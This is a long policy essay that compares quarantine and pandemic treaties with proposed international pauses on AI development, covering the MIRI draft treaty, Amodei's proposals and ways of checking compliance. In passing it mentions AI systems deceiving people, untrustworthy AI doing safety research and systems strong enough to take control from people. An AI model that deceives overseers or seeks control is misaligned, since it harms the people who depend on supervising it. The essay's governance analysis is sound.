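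Food prices soared inside the cordon, and residents told reporters that they had bribed soldiers and police to let them out. President Ellen Johnson Sirleaf had planned to keep the cordon for 21 days but lifted it after ten. She later conceded that sending in troops had increased tension. The cordon shut the healthy in with the infected, the same fault Judge Morrow had found in San Francisco's in 1900. The people who could pay to leave were no less likely to carry the virus than those who could not.

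That December, Robert Blair, Benjamin Morse and Lily Tsai surveyed more than 1,500 people across Monrovia for *Public Health and Public Trust* (2017). Those who distrusted the government were less likely to take precautions at home, obey limits on gatherings or support the safe burial of victims. But they understood Ebola's symptoms and how it spread as well as others did, so ignorance does not explain the difference. Trust in international charities made no difference to compliance.

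The survey cannot prove that distrust caused people to disobey. People who had suffered more hardship during the epidemic also trusted the government less, so harsh measures may have created some of the distrust that then undermined them. Controlling the epidemic may also build trust. Arthur, Horng and colleagues (2022), in *Community trust of government and non-governmental organizations during the 2014-16 Ebola epidemic*, note that trust seemed to improve as cases fell. Ali, Wells and Rose (2021), in *Contextualizing Risk Perception and Trust in the Community-Based Response*, attribute much of the turnaround in Liberia's epidemic to measures that local communities helped to run.

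### Detecting AI projects and restraining rivals

Outbreaks came to light faster after 2003, even though no government paid a fine for concealing one. An international AI agency could similarly do useful work before states agreed on penalties. It could collect satellite images, chip sales records and employee reports. It could also ask a government about a suspicious data centre and publish any refusal to answer within a day or two.

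An agency monitoring a moratorium on AI development would have less information than WHO does. Sick people visit clinics and their relatives talk, whereas a secret training run might have only a few dozen witnesses, all under contract. Beijing's hospitals hid patients from visiting experts for a few hours, and a company could more easily pause a training run. The agency would therefore need the right to inspect at short notice without consent, which governments have accepted for chemical weapons but not for disease.

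Penalties would matter more for restraint. Roughly three quarters of states followed WHO's advice on barriers in 2009 and 2014, though many may never have wanted a ban. That level of compliance would not protect an AI moratorium if the United States or China were in the other quarter. According to Burci and colleagues, a treaty can usually achieve only two of wide membership, ambitious rules and high compliance. While few countries can train frontier models, an AI treaty could start with a small membership and concentrate on ambitious rules and high compliance. It would need more members as chips and expertise spread.

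An official warning about AI might also provoke the behaviour it was meant to prevent. If an agency announced that developers were close to a dangerous capability, some governments might try to build it first or stockpile chips. Members could reduce that risk by agreeing beforehand on what each would do after a warning, such as stopping its largest training runs on the same day and admitting inspectors to confirm that it had.

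The Monrovia survey suggests that warnings would also not persuade everyone inside a country. An engineer who understands the dangers of advanced AI may still help to evade a moratorium if he thinks the officials enforcing it are incompetent or protecting a favoured company.

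## Covid-19 and the rules written after it, 2020–2026

On 23 January 2020 the Chinese authorities closed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, to contain a new coronavirus, but travellers had already carried it abroad. Covid-19 was much harder to stop than SARS because roughly half of infections came from people who had no symptoms at the time. By April most governments had closed their borders or ordered people to stay at home.

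Historians know little about how many people obeyed earlier quarantines. In 2020 researchers could survey a population every week, follow its movements through mobile phones and use the genes of the virus to trace an outbreak to one hotel. They could therefore measure how often the virus escaped quarantine and whether people tired of the rules.

### Hotel quarantine in Australia and New Zealand

Australia and New Zealand tried to keep the virus out by requiring almost everyone who arrived from abroad to spend 14 days in a guarded hotel. In *Failures of quarantine systems for preventing COVID‐19 outbreaks*, Grout, Katar and colleagues (2021) searched government websites for every escape up to 15 June 2021 and found 32. They counted an escape when a border worker, a health worker or someone in the community caught the virus through the quarantine system, but not when guests infected one another.

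| Place | Travellers in quarantine | Infected travellers | Failures | Failures per 1,000 infected travellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 499,223 | 4,251 | 22 | 5.2 |
| – New South Wales | 218,457 | 1,907 | 9 | 4.7 |
| – Victoria | 83,904 | 550 | 5 | 9.1 |
| – Northern Territory | 16,378 | 153 | 0 | 0 |
| New Zealand | 145,759 | 955 | 10 | 10.5 |

Across both countries, the virus escaped quarantine about once for every 20,000 travellers, or once for every 163 infected ones. At that rate, a country that admits 163 infected travellers has a 63% chance of at least one escape. Grout and colleagues linked nine lockdowns to escapes. One escape started Victoria's second wave in 2020, which killed more than 800 people and kept Melbourne in lockdown for nearly four months.

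The true number of failures was probably higher. Early in the pandemic, only 19% of the virus's introductions into New Zealand led to more than one further case, so some escapes must have died out before anyone noticed. New Zealand's failure rate may also have been higher because it tested its border workers more, not because its hotels were worse.

The virus mostly escaped quarantine through staff, who went home after their shifts. *Vaccination and testing of the border workforce for COVID-19* reports 12 breaches in Australia between July 2020 and March 2021, each involving an infected border worker. In Melbourne, guests infected private security guards, and at the public inquiry that followed, no minister or official took responsibility for the decision to hire them. Some Australian states later banned quarantine staff from taking second jobs.

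Howard Springs, a former workers' camp near Darwin, had no failures, and Victoria decided to build a similar site. Housing travellers in separate open-air cabins is a sensible design, but the camp's record is weak evidence for it. The whole Northern Territory received only 153 infected travellers, and at the national rate that number would lead to an expected 0.8 failures.

*Opening up safely*, a study of 30 Australian outbreaks and clusters, found that genetic sequencing linked all but one to quarantine facilities. Very few infections, therefore, got past the border by any other route. By the end of 2021 Australia had recorded about 2,200 Covid deaths and New Zealand about 50, while the United States had recorded more than 800,000. Australia and New Zealand had the advantage of being islands, like the jurisdictions that succeeded in 1918. They also limited how many people could enter, which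 left tens of thousands of Australians stuck abroad.

### Self-isolation in Britain

Most governments posted no guards and relied on people to stay at home. *Adherence to the test, trace, and isolate system in the UK* (Smith, Potts and colleagues, 2021) analysed 37 surveys with about 2,000 participants each. Between late October 2020 and January 2021, only 42.5% of people with Covid symptoms said they had stayed in for the required ten days. About 70% of people without symptoms said they would do so if they fell ill. A 2022 correction fixed two data errors, and the journal's editors agreed that the main findings were still reliable.

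The most common reason for going out was to buy groceries or visit a pharmacy (21.5%). Another 15.8% went to work, about 15% said their symptoms had not lasted, and 12.2% were too bored to stay in. Only about half of all participants could name the main symptoms, so many people may not have known that the rule applied to them. Some breaches also did little harm. *Intention to adhere to test, trace, and isolate during the COVID‐19 pandemic* cites interviews with people who went out to exercise but kept away from others. But more people probably break a rule than admit it to a researcher.

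Better compliance alone would not have been enough. Suppose that each case infected three people without controls and that half of infections came from people without symptoms. If every patient had isolated at the first symptom, each case would still have led to 1.5 others, by the formula Fraser and colleagues applied to SARS. If 42.5% had isolated and the rest had changed nothing, each case would have led to about 2.4.

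Money affected who could comply. Across the full set of surveys, people in financial hardship were less likely to isolate, although the link was not significant in the smaller group that Smith and colleagues used for the ten-day figure. The government first asked people with symptoms to stay at home in March 2020, but it did not start paying £500 to those on low incomes until the end of September. Until then, many employees had only statutory sick pay, about £96 a week. In an Israeli survey from early 2020 by Moran Bodas and Kobi Peleg, 94% of people said they would isolate if the state replaced their wages, and fewer than 57% if it did not. Both figures are probably too high, since fewer people in Britain isolated than said they would, but the difference between them is large.

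### Did people tire of the rules?

In March 2020 British officials worried that people would tire of restrictions that began too early. Many behavioural scientists objected that there was hardly any evidence for such fatigue. *A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues, 2021) looked for signs of it in nearly 240,000 survey responses from 14 countries and in mobile-phone data from 124. The study compared each later month of 2020 with the first 30 days after a country's first compulsory measure, adjusting for how strict the rules were at the time.

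By the sixth month, self-reported physical distancing had gradually fallen by 15%. The phone data showed a steeper drop, with people giving up 44% of the extra time they had at first spent at home. Both measures then recovered slightly. Mask-wearing, which takes less effort than distancing, rose throughout, by nearly half, even after the researchers allowed for stricter mask rules.

Fatigue is only one possible explanation for the fall in distancing. People may have decided the danger was smaller than they had feared, or may have run short of money, although distancing fell at least as much in rich countries as in poor ones. The psychologists Stephen Reicher and John Drury argued in *Pandemic fatigue?* (2021) that most people in Britain were still following the rules, and that those who did not isolate were often unable to rather than unwilling. The British surveys partly support this. The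 share of people with symptoms who had not left home at all was roughly stable until October 2020 and then rose.

Later research supports both sides. *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence*, a Dutch study of more than 20,000 people, found that adherence was mostly stable between December 2020 and March 2022, while support for the rules rose and fell with the severity of the epidemic. *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* found that Danes and Germans who felt wearier followed the advice less. An experiment in the same paper manipulated people's motivation, and those with less of it had weaker intentions to comply. Fatigue therefore seems to be real, but it did not make most people stop complying within two years.

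How long a restriction lasts may matter more to people than how much it covers. *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* describes a German experiment in which people were less willing to accept a lockdown the longer it would last, but cared much less about how extensive it was.

Countries with more trust had better results, though nobody has shown that trust caused them. Petherick and colleagues found that distancing declined less in countries where people trusted one another. At the lowest point, adherence measured by visits to shops and places of recreation had fallen by about 15 percentage points in those countries and 24 in the others. Trust in institutions made no meaningful difference. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022), a comparison of 177 countries in The Lancet, found fewer infections where people had more trust in one another and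 in their government. Again, the link with trust in other people was stronger. Countries with more trust also tend to have less inequality and better housing, and statistical adjustments only partly account for such differences.

### The cost of rules and the cost of fear

The world economy shrank by about 3% in 2020, but much of that loss would have happened without any restrictions. To estimate how much the restrictions caused, economists compared neighbouring places with different rules and similar outbreaks. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson did this in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2020), using phone records of visits to more than two million American businesses. Some metropolitan areas lie across a county or state line, so shops a few miles apart could be under different orders. Customer traffic fell by 60% in the spring of 2020, and the orders accounted for only seven percentage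 points of that. People had begun to stay away before the orders came, and they avoided crowded shops in particular.

A comparison of Denmark and Sweden had a similar result. Denmark closed much of its economy in March 2020 and Sweden did not, yet customers of a bank operating in both countries cut their spending by 29% in Denmark and 25% in Sweden. Such comparisons may understate the effect of rules, because a lockdown in one place can frighten people in the next. They also cover only a few weeks, but they are better evidence than the manufacturing figures from 1918 because they compare similar places over the same weeks.

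### How China sustained zero-Covid and dropped it

For almost three years, China tried to stop every chain of infection. Anyone arriving from abroad spent two weeks or more in quarantine. People needed a green code on a phone app to enter a shop or board a train. When a case appeared, officials tested whole cities within days, moved infected people to hospitals or isolation centres, quarantined their contacts and sealed buildings or districts. Neighbourhood committees watched the doors and organised food. Local officials had strong reasons to be strict, because the Communist Party dismissed those who let outbreaks grow.

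The policy was also popular for a long time because most people benefited from it without much hardship. After Wuhan reopened in April 2020, life in most cities was close to normal. The economy grew by about 2% that year, when most large economies shrank, and by more than 8% in 2021. The official death count for mainland China was only about 5,200 in November 2022. That figure may be too low, but a large epidemic would have been hard to conceal for so long.

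The Omicron variant, which spread faster and earlier in an infection, made each outbreak more expensive to stop. In late March 2022 the authorities began closing Shanghai, a city of 25 million, for what they said would be a few days. Most residents stayed locked in until June, and some ran short of food. The city's output in the second quarter was 13.7% lower than a year earlier. Few people in Shanghai had avoided shops out of fear before the closure, so the rules caused most of this loss, unlike the American losses of 2020. Guangdong province reported spending about 71 billion yuan on Covid control in 2022, over 50% more than the year before. National growth fell to about 3%, against a target of around 5.5%.

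On 24 November 2022 a fire in a block of flats in Urumqi, in China's far west, killed ten people. Many Chinese believed that lockdown barriers had trapped the victims, which officials denied. Crowds gathered in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities over the following days, and some called for President Xi Jinping to resign. On 7 December the government ended most compulsory testing and let infected people stay at home. A month later it ended quarantine for arriving travellers.

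The protests cannot have started the retreat, because the government had already shortened quarantines and stopped tracing the contacts of contacts on 11 November, two weeks before the fire. Kathy Leung and colleagues, who modelled the epidemic in Beijing for Nature Medicine in 2023, estimated that by 18 November each case in the city was leading to more than three others. They put the peak of infections at 11 December, only four days after the main rules ended, so the wave must have been well under way when the rules ended. The variant was probably the most important cause, because it made the policy more burdensome and less likely to succeed. The protests better explain the speed of the final change. No outsider has seen the leadership's discussions, so how much each cause mattered remains a judgement.

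China's government had never published conditions for ending zero-Covid and had not prepared for the end. Only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster dose, and pharmacies quickly ran out of fever medicine. Officials reported about 60,000 deaths in hospitals in the first five weeks. *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* (Xiao et al., 2023) estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among adults in December 2022 and January 2023. The study extrapolated from obituaries at three universities and from internet searches, so its range was wide, from about 0.7 to 4.4 million.

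In mid-2021, by contrast, Australia's federal and state leaders agreed to relax restrictions in stages, once 70% and then 80% of people aged 16 and over had received two vaccine doses. New South Wales and Victoria ended their lockdowns that October after reaching the first target. Many Australians still died of Covid in 2022, but most people had been able to get vaccinated before they were exposed to the virus, and they had known what conditions had to be met for restrictions to ease. The plan did not bind every state, and Western Australia kept its border closed until March 2022.

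### South Africa reports Omicron

South African scientists identified Omicron within about two weeks of the earliest known sample. South Africa reported it to WHO on 24 November 2021, and the scientists announced it publicly the next day. That evening the British government banned flights from six southern African countries. By 28 November, according to WHO, 56 countries had imposed travel measures to delay the variant. The United States barred most foreign travellers from eight African countries.

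Dutch laboratories then found Omicron in samples from 19 and 23 November, so it was already in Europe when South Africa reported it. The United States did not extend its travel ban to the Netherlands. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its skill in detecting new variants. The bans came at the start of the country's summer tourist season. The geneticist Tulio de Oliveira, who led the team that found Omicron, also warned that laboratories could run out of sequencing chemicals because fewer flights were arriving.

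The bans may have gained other countries a few days, which had some value while they were giving booster doses. Britain removed the last African countries from its list in mid-December, when Omicron was already spreading widely at home, and the United States lifted its ban at the end of the year. South Africa suffered immediate losses from reporting and received little in return, as Peru had in 1991 and India in 1994. It kept reporting, and a few months later its scientists announced two more variants. But a country with independent laboratories and a free press would have struggled to keep them secret, and nobody knows how many other governments saw the bans and decided to report less.

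### Amending the Regulations

In 2022 WHO's members began negotiating amendments to the International Health Regulations and a separate pandemic treaty, and they adopted the amendments on 1 June 2024. KFF's *The International Health Regulations and the U.S.* (2024), a guide from an American health policy organisation, describes the main changes. WHO's director-general can now declare a "pandemic emergency", a level above the existing international emergency. Each government must name an authority to carry out the rules, and a committee of member states helps governments comply but cannot punish them.

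Members had until 19 July 2025 to reject the amendments or enter reservations under WHO's opt-out procedure, according to the South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries. The amendments took effect on 19 September for members that did neither. The United States sent its rejection on 18 July, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025). Italy and Israel were among the few other members that rejected them.

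The American government helped write the amendments it later rejected. Under President Biden, it proposed changes, served as a vice-chair of the talks and asked for clearer warning levels and better compliance. KFF found that the final text included most of these priorities. Republicans in Congress objected that the amendments might threaten American sovereignty, though nothing in them let WHO dictate domestic policy. Donald Trump returned to office before the deadline for rejecting the amendments.

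### The Pandemic Agreement's missing annex

The treaty took longer because its negotiators missed their 2024 deadline over what the NUS Centre for International Law (2024) called considerable political differences between developed and developing countries. WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, after leaving the hardest question to an annex. Governments cannot sign the agreement until they have adopted the annex, and 60 must then ratify it before it takes effect.

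The annex is meant to set up a system of pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In exchange, manufacturers in the system would make up to 20% of their vaccines, tests and treatments available to WHO during a pandemic, donating at least half of that. The bargain resembles the one at Dresden in 1893, except that reporting countries would receive medicines instead of limits on trade restrictions.

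Governments had hoped to finish the annex by May 2026. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reported that in September they were still discussing which laboratories and databases would take part, and even what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential. African countries want samples and data to stay under national or regional control, so that a company must sign a benefit-sharing contract before it can use them. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, reported that Pakistan's delegate told the November talks that countries would share confidently "when they can see what comes back". Those talks also ended without an annex, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target.

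### The United States leaves WHO

The United States joined WHO in 1948 under a resolution of Congress that reserved the right to leave on a year's notice. Trump gave notice in July 2020, and Biden cancelled it on his first day in office, before it took effect. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. WHO said the United States still owed about $260 million in dues. The organisation had already cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth, largely because it was losing its biggest donor.

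Most other governments have continued to work together without the United States. On 12 October 2026 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on pandemic preparedness by 153 votes to three. The United States, Israel and Argentina voted against it, according to *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness* (Cullinan, 2026). The American delegate objected, among other things, to its references to the Regulations and the Pandemic Agreement. The vote shows broad support for cooperation, but governments gave up little by voting for the declaration, because it is not binding and, as a group of civil society organisations complained, has few measurable commitments.

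| Instrument | State of the rules in December 2026 | Position of the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 amendments to the Regulations | In force since September 2025 for states that did not reject them | Rejected |
| Pandemic Agreement | Adopted in May 2025, but not open for signature until the annex is finished | Left the negotiations in January 2025 |
| WHO constitution | In force | Left in January 2026 |

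### Exit terms, compensation and elections

An AI moratorium could end as suddenly as zero-Covid did if its burdens kept growing and nobody had agreed on the conditions for lifting it. The Australian targets were credible because anyone could check how many people had been vaccinated. Members of an AI treaty would need conditions that outsiders could check in the same way, and should write them before the halt begins, while nobody knows which country those conditions will favour. If no test for safe development exists yet, they could start with a fixed term and a vote on renewal. The Chinese government gained almost three years from zero-Covid and still left many of its oldest citizens poorly protected, so treaty members would also need to track whether safety research was making progress.

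The studies of fatigue are a weaker guide to how the public would respond to an AI pause. Lockdowns kept people from their families and jobs every day, while most people would hardly notice, at least at first, that companies had stopped training larger models. Pressure to end a pause would come sooner from developers, chip makers and investors, who are few, organised and well funded. Voters might join them later if they believed the pause was holding back medicines or wages.

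Some of those who would lose from a pause should therefore know from the first day what they will receive. Britain's payments came six months after people began losing wages. A government could guarantee the pay of laboratory staff, some of whom might otherwise move to a hidden project. It could also buy computing time for safety research or medicine from companies with idle data centres. Fully compensating investors would be extremely expensive and hard to defend to taxpayers. Countries without frontier developers would also want something, such as access to existing models. An AI agreement should settle these benefits in its main text, because the Pandemic Agreement's negotiators postponed their dispute over benefits and that dispute has blocked the whole treaty.

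Staff were the weak point in hotel quarantine, and they could also be one during a pause in AI development. Companies would still be running their existing models, and thousands of employees and contractors might work near the systems that hold the weights. Even a failure rate as low as the hotels' would be dangerous if one stolen copy of the weights gave a covert project most of what it needed.

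A newly elected president could withdraw the United States from an AI treaty, as one did from WHO. Requiring approval by two thirds of the Senate would make the treaty harder to join but not necessarily harder to leave. Presidents have withdrawn from arms control treaties that the Senate had approved, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Congress could better protect a moratorium by also writing its limits into domestic law, which a president cannot repeal alone. A long notice period for withdrawal would give other members time to respond, provided that inspectors stayed in the data centres until it ended.

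WHO can still track outbreaks and send out vaccines without American membership, but with less money. An AI moratorium would lose most of its purpose if the United States, which has the largest data centres, resumed training. China would then have little reason to keep its own developers idle, and might start preparing to resume on the day the United States gave notice of withdrawal.

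## Proposals to pause AI and check compliance, 2023–2026

The Regulations that WHO's members amended in 2024 went back to 1892. Campaigners for a pause in AI development had no treaty to revise, so they started with an open letter. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The organisers wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly. But the letter did not explain how to measure a system's power before training it, or how anyone would check compliance. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading company paused its training. Elon Musk, who had signed, launched the AI company xAI four months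 later.

In October 2025 the same institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public strongly supported it. The ban would last until these conditions were met rather than for a fixed term, but the statement did not say who would decide whether they had been met. A month later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, published the much more detailed draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

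### A halt or a slower pace

Amodei wrote in his September 2026 essay that the pause proposed in the 2023 letter had "made little sense back then". He argued that developers would not have known what to do with the time, because the models of 2023 were too weak to act coherently on their own or to deceive people in any significant way. He compared working on their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are capable enough, and go wrong in enough ways, for researchers to make good use of a pause now.

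To gain that time, Amodei proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators. He also proposed that companies and governments in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He warned that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. In November he added an outline for legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

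Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades because they doubt that lessons from today's models will carry over to much more capable ones. Researchers can test a safety method on a weak system, see it fail and try again. If the method failed on a system strong enough to take control from people, the failure could be permanent and they might not get another try. Some researchers hope to shorten the wait by having AI systems do the safety research during a brief pause. Scher and colleagues accept that this might work but call it "an irresponsible gamble", since the systems doing the research might themselves be untrustworthy. Nobody can settle the matter by experiment today because the much more capable systems do not exist.

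They also disagree about when to stop. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous system, and that the longer governments wait, the more chips will be scattered around the world. A government that waited for clear evidence of danger might therefore find a halt impossible to enforce. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Under the MIRI draft, China would stop too, so the strength of his objection depends on whether anyone could detect Chinese violations.

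### The MIRI draft treaty

Scher and colleagues say they are neither policymakers nor experts in international law, and they call their numbers guesses. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but no one can reliably predict that before training, so they propose limiting the number of computing operations used to train it.

| Operations used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training, below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without a report |
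| Training, 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance, approved methods only, inspectors at the site |
| Training, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, the model that prompted the 2023 letter. That is twenty times the proposed limit, so the treaty would ban training new models on that scale. People could still use existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the weights of many of them, so no government could recall them all. The treaty caps further training at a lower level to stop people from making such models much more capable.

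For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to hand over all its training code, give supervised access to its data and wait for written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. Either inspector could refuse or demand changes. The commentary on the draft contradicts this, describing such runs as needing a report but no approval. Requiring approval would give the United States and China each a veto over every training run of this size in every member country. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, but either country could veto an exception.

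Any linked group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a registered, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of that size would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Governments would have 120 days to find and register their clusters, then would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Large data centres could stay in place under private ownership, while owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger facility and use them remotely. Training split across small unregistered sites is a recognised gap in this approach.

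Better algorithms would also weaken the treaty's limit on cluster size. The computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability has been falling by about two thirds a year. To keep the same margin of safety, the treaty's members would have to cut the limit from 16 H100s to about five after one year, and to less than one after three. Inspectors would soon have to look for ordinary computers. The draft therefore also bans research into better training methods. This ban is its most controversial provision and the hardest to check.

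#### Who would run it

The treaty would be governed by an executive council whose only members at first would be the United States and China. The council would act by consensus and appoint the head of the technical body, which would employ the specialists. In an emergency, the technical body could change a threshold for 30 days, after which the change would lapse unless the council approved it. Scher and colleagues defend this concentration of power as a reflection of who matters in AI. But the Ottoman and Persian delegates of the nineteenth century objected less to quarantine than to having other empires write the rules, and Brazil or India might object to the treaty for the same reason.

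The council would also approve challenge inspections, which a member can request when it suspects another of hiding something. If the consensus rule applied to these inspections, the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by letting a challenge inspection go ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it. But no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because governments did not want to provoke a request in return.

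The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors for AI, but China does not accept that Taiwan can sign treaties. Scher and colleagues suggest copying a nuclear safeguards arrangement that lets international inspectors visit Taiwanese reactors even though Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

#### Countries that stayed out

Members would need approval to sell one another AI chips, and would normally get it. Sales to non-members would normally be refused, as would sales of the machines that make chips. Non-members would also need permission to buy other advanced chips, which the draft defines broadly enough to include the processors in ordinary phones. They could still rent computing time in members' data centres, which inspectors would monitor, unless the members decided to stop the rentals too.

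This would give most countries a strong reason to join. It would also require the United States to reverse its policy towards China, since Chinese companies could normally buy American chips once China was a member. Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls while it negotiates with China. American officials would have to decide whether they trusted the inspections enough to give up controls that already slow a rival. The United States could still withhold chip-making machines, because the council would have to approve any transfer of them unanimously.

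If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would begin with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and could escalate to disrupting the project. Scher and colleagues think concentrating chips in a few places would deter cheating because the chips would be easier to watch and to strike. For the same reason, a defence ministry might not want to concentrate its chips.

Their conditions for lifting the halt include a safety research field with years of demonstrated success, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. These conditions are reasonable but much less definite than Australia's vaccination targets. A government that wanted to resume development could claim that researchers had reached a consensus, and another could deny it.

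### What inspectors could find out

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assesses how well states could check compliance with several kinds of AI agreement. It concludes that states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared project. They could not yet verify compliance with rules about what computers in data centres do, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Rules on AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to check even then, because weapons move around and armies keep them secret.

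Scher and colleagues, by contrast, believe that their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now. The two assessments are not independent, because Aaron Scher also co-wrote the Oxford report, which has 27 authors. They differ partly because their assumptions differ. The MIRI draft would require operators to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify, and an inspector can easily confirm that a chip is off. Harack and colleagues look for methods that would work while companies, armies and intelligence agencies keep using AI for confidential purposes.

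A halt that began soon would therefore depend on blunt methods, as early quarantines did. Ragusa held healthy and infected travellers alike because no doctor could tell them apart, and the treaty's members might have to turn off harmless data centres for a similar reason. Each year of work on better methods would reduce the need for such shutdowns, so even opponents of a pause have a good reason to fund it.

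| Means | What it could reveal | Access needed | How ready it is | Secrets it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | A country's total computing capacity, and missing chips | Factory, sales and transport records | Usable now for large sites, difficult for small ones | Locations of military and intelligence computers |
| Inspecting data centres | Undeclared chips, or changes to a site | Entry at short notice | Usable now | Layout, security and customers |
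| Monitoring what chips do | Forbidden training at a declared site | Sensors, operating records or special hardware | Simple methods now, robust ones after about five years of work | Model designs, user data and government work |
| Checking research | New training methods | Code and records of experiments | Some methods usable, others undeveloped | Unpublished algorithms |
| Interviewing staff | Hidden projects and false records | Private conversations with researchers and technicians | Usable now | Anything the employee knows |
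| Embedding evaluators | Unsafe training and broken commitments | Access like an employee's | Begun at Anthropic, untried between rival states | Nearly all of a company's secrets |

#### Gates and inspectors

Chip factories are the closest thing AI has to the gates of a sanitary cordon. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and two or three companies dominate production of the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could register each chip as it was made and follow it to a data centre. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles set a precedent by letting American and Soviet inspectors watch the exits of certain missile factories for up to 13 years, weigh vehicles and sometimes x-ray them. Chips are harder to identify than missiles because their outsides reveal little about what they can do, so inspectors would also have to follow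 production inside the factory.

The comparison with a gate fails for chips that have already left the factory. The Habsburg guards could start with a healthy territory behind them, but companies already own millions of AI chips. A treaty that tracked only new chips would leave enough for many dangerous training runs. Officials would have to trace existing chips through sales records, electricity use and law enforcement, and smuggling would make this harder. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 H100s are hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find those with 10,000, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000. Chips become obsolete within a few years, so a hidden stock would gradually lose its value if treaty members controlled all new production.

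Data-centre inspectors would do the work that health officers did in ports, though a large data centre is smaller and simpler to visit than most ports were. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any registered cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. Governments have accepted comparable visits before. American and Russian inspectors made hundreds in the first few years of the 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities.

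A visit can establish that the registered chips are present and that nobody has added others, but not whether they are training a forbidden model, because chips look the same whatever they are doing. A health officer could at least see whether a sailor had swellings.

#### Certificates for computation

To find out whether chips are training models or serving users, inspectors could start with a declaration from the operator that, like a bill of health, would list what each group of chips had done and when. They could check it against measurements of power, heat and network traffic, since training usually requires chips to exchange far more data than serving users does. Inspectors could also limit the speed of connections between chips so that they could run existing models but not train large ones.

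Inspectors can check a declaration by repeating the work it describes, which was not possible with a bill of health. If an operator says that certain chips ran a certain program on certain data, inspectors can run it again and see whether they get the same result. An officer in Marseille could not go back in time to see whether the port of Sidon had been healthy in January. Rerunning the program shows only that the declared work was real. To know whether the operator had declared everything the chips did, inspectors would also need measurements of how busy the chips had been.

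The inspectors would also need the program and the data, which may contain trade secrets, patients' records or military plans. States might believe that the openness needed to prove their compliance would make them less safe. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and consider it the central political problem for some agreements. They propose that engineers build simple verification devices and install them in data centres, and that governments set up a separate data centre whose equipment both sides have checked. This second centre could test confidential material without revealing it. The cryptography for this is well developed, but nobody has yet built such a system at the scale a treaty would need.

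Chips could eventually have built-in mechanisms that report how they are being used. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by other researchers that chip designers would need two to five years to develop mechanisms that could withstand tampering by a capable government. Replacing or adapting existing chips would take longer. Scher and colleagues saw little progress in the year after the estimate appeared. Their draft would also let the council disable chips remotely if it could not confirm that a member was complying. A government that ran hospitals or air defences on those chips would be very reluctant to grant that power.

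#### Algorithms need no port

Quarantine officials could hold a bale of cotton in a lazaretto because it had to arrive somewhere. A better training method can cross a border in an e-mail or in a researcher's memory, with no visible sign for inspectors to detect, and the sender still has it afterwards. A single discovery can also matter more than a warehouse of chips. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, cut the computing operations needed for a given ability by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of normal progress.

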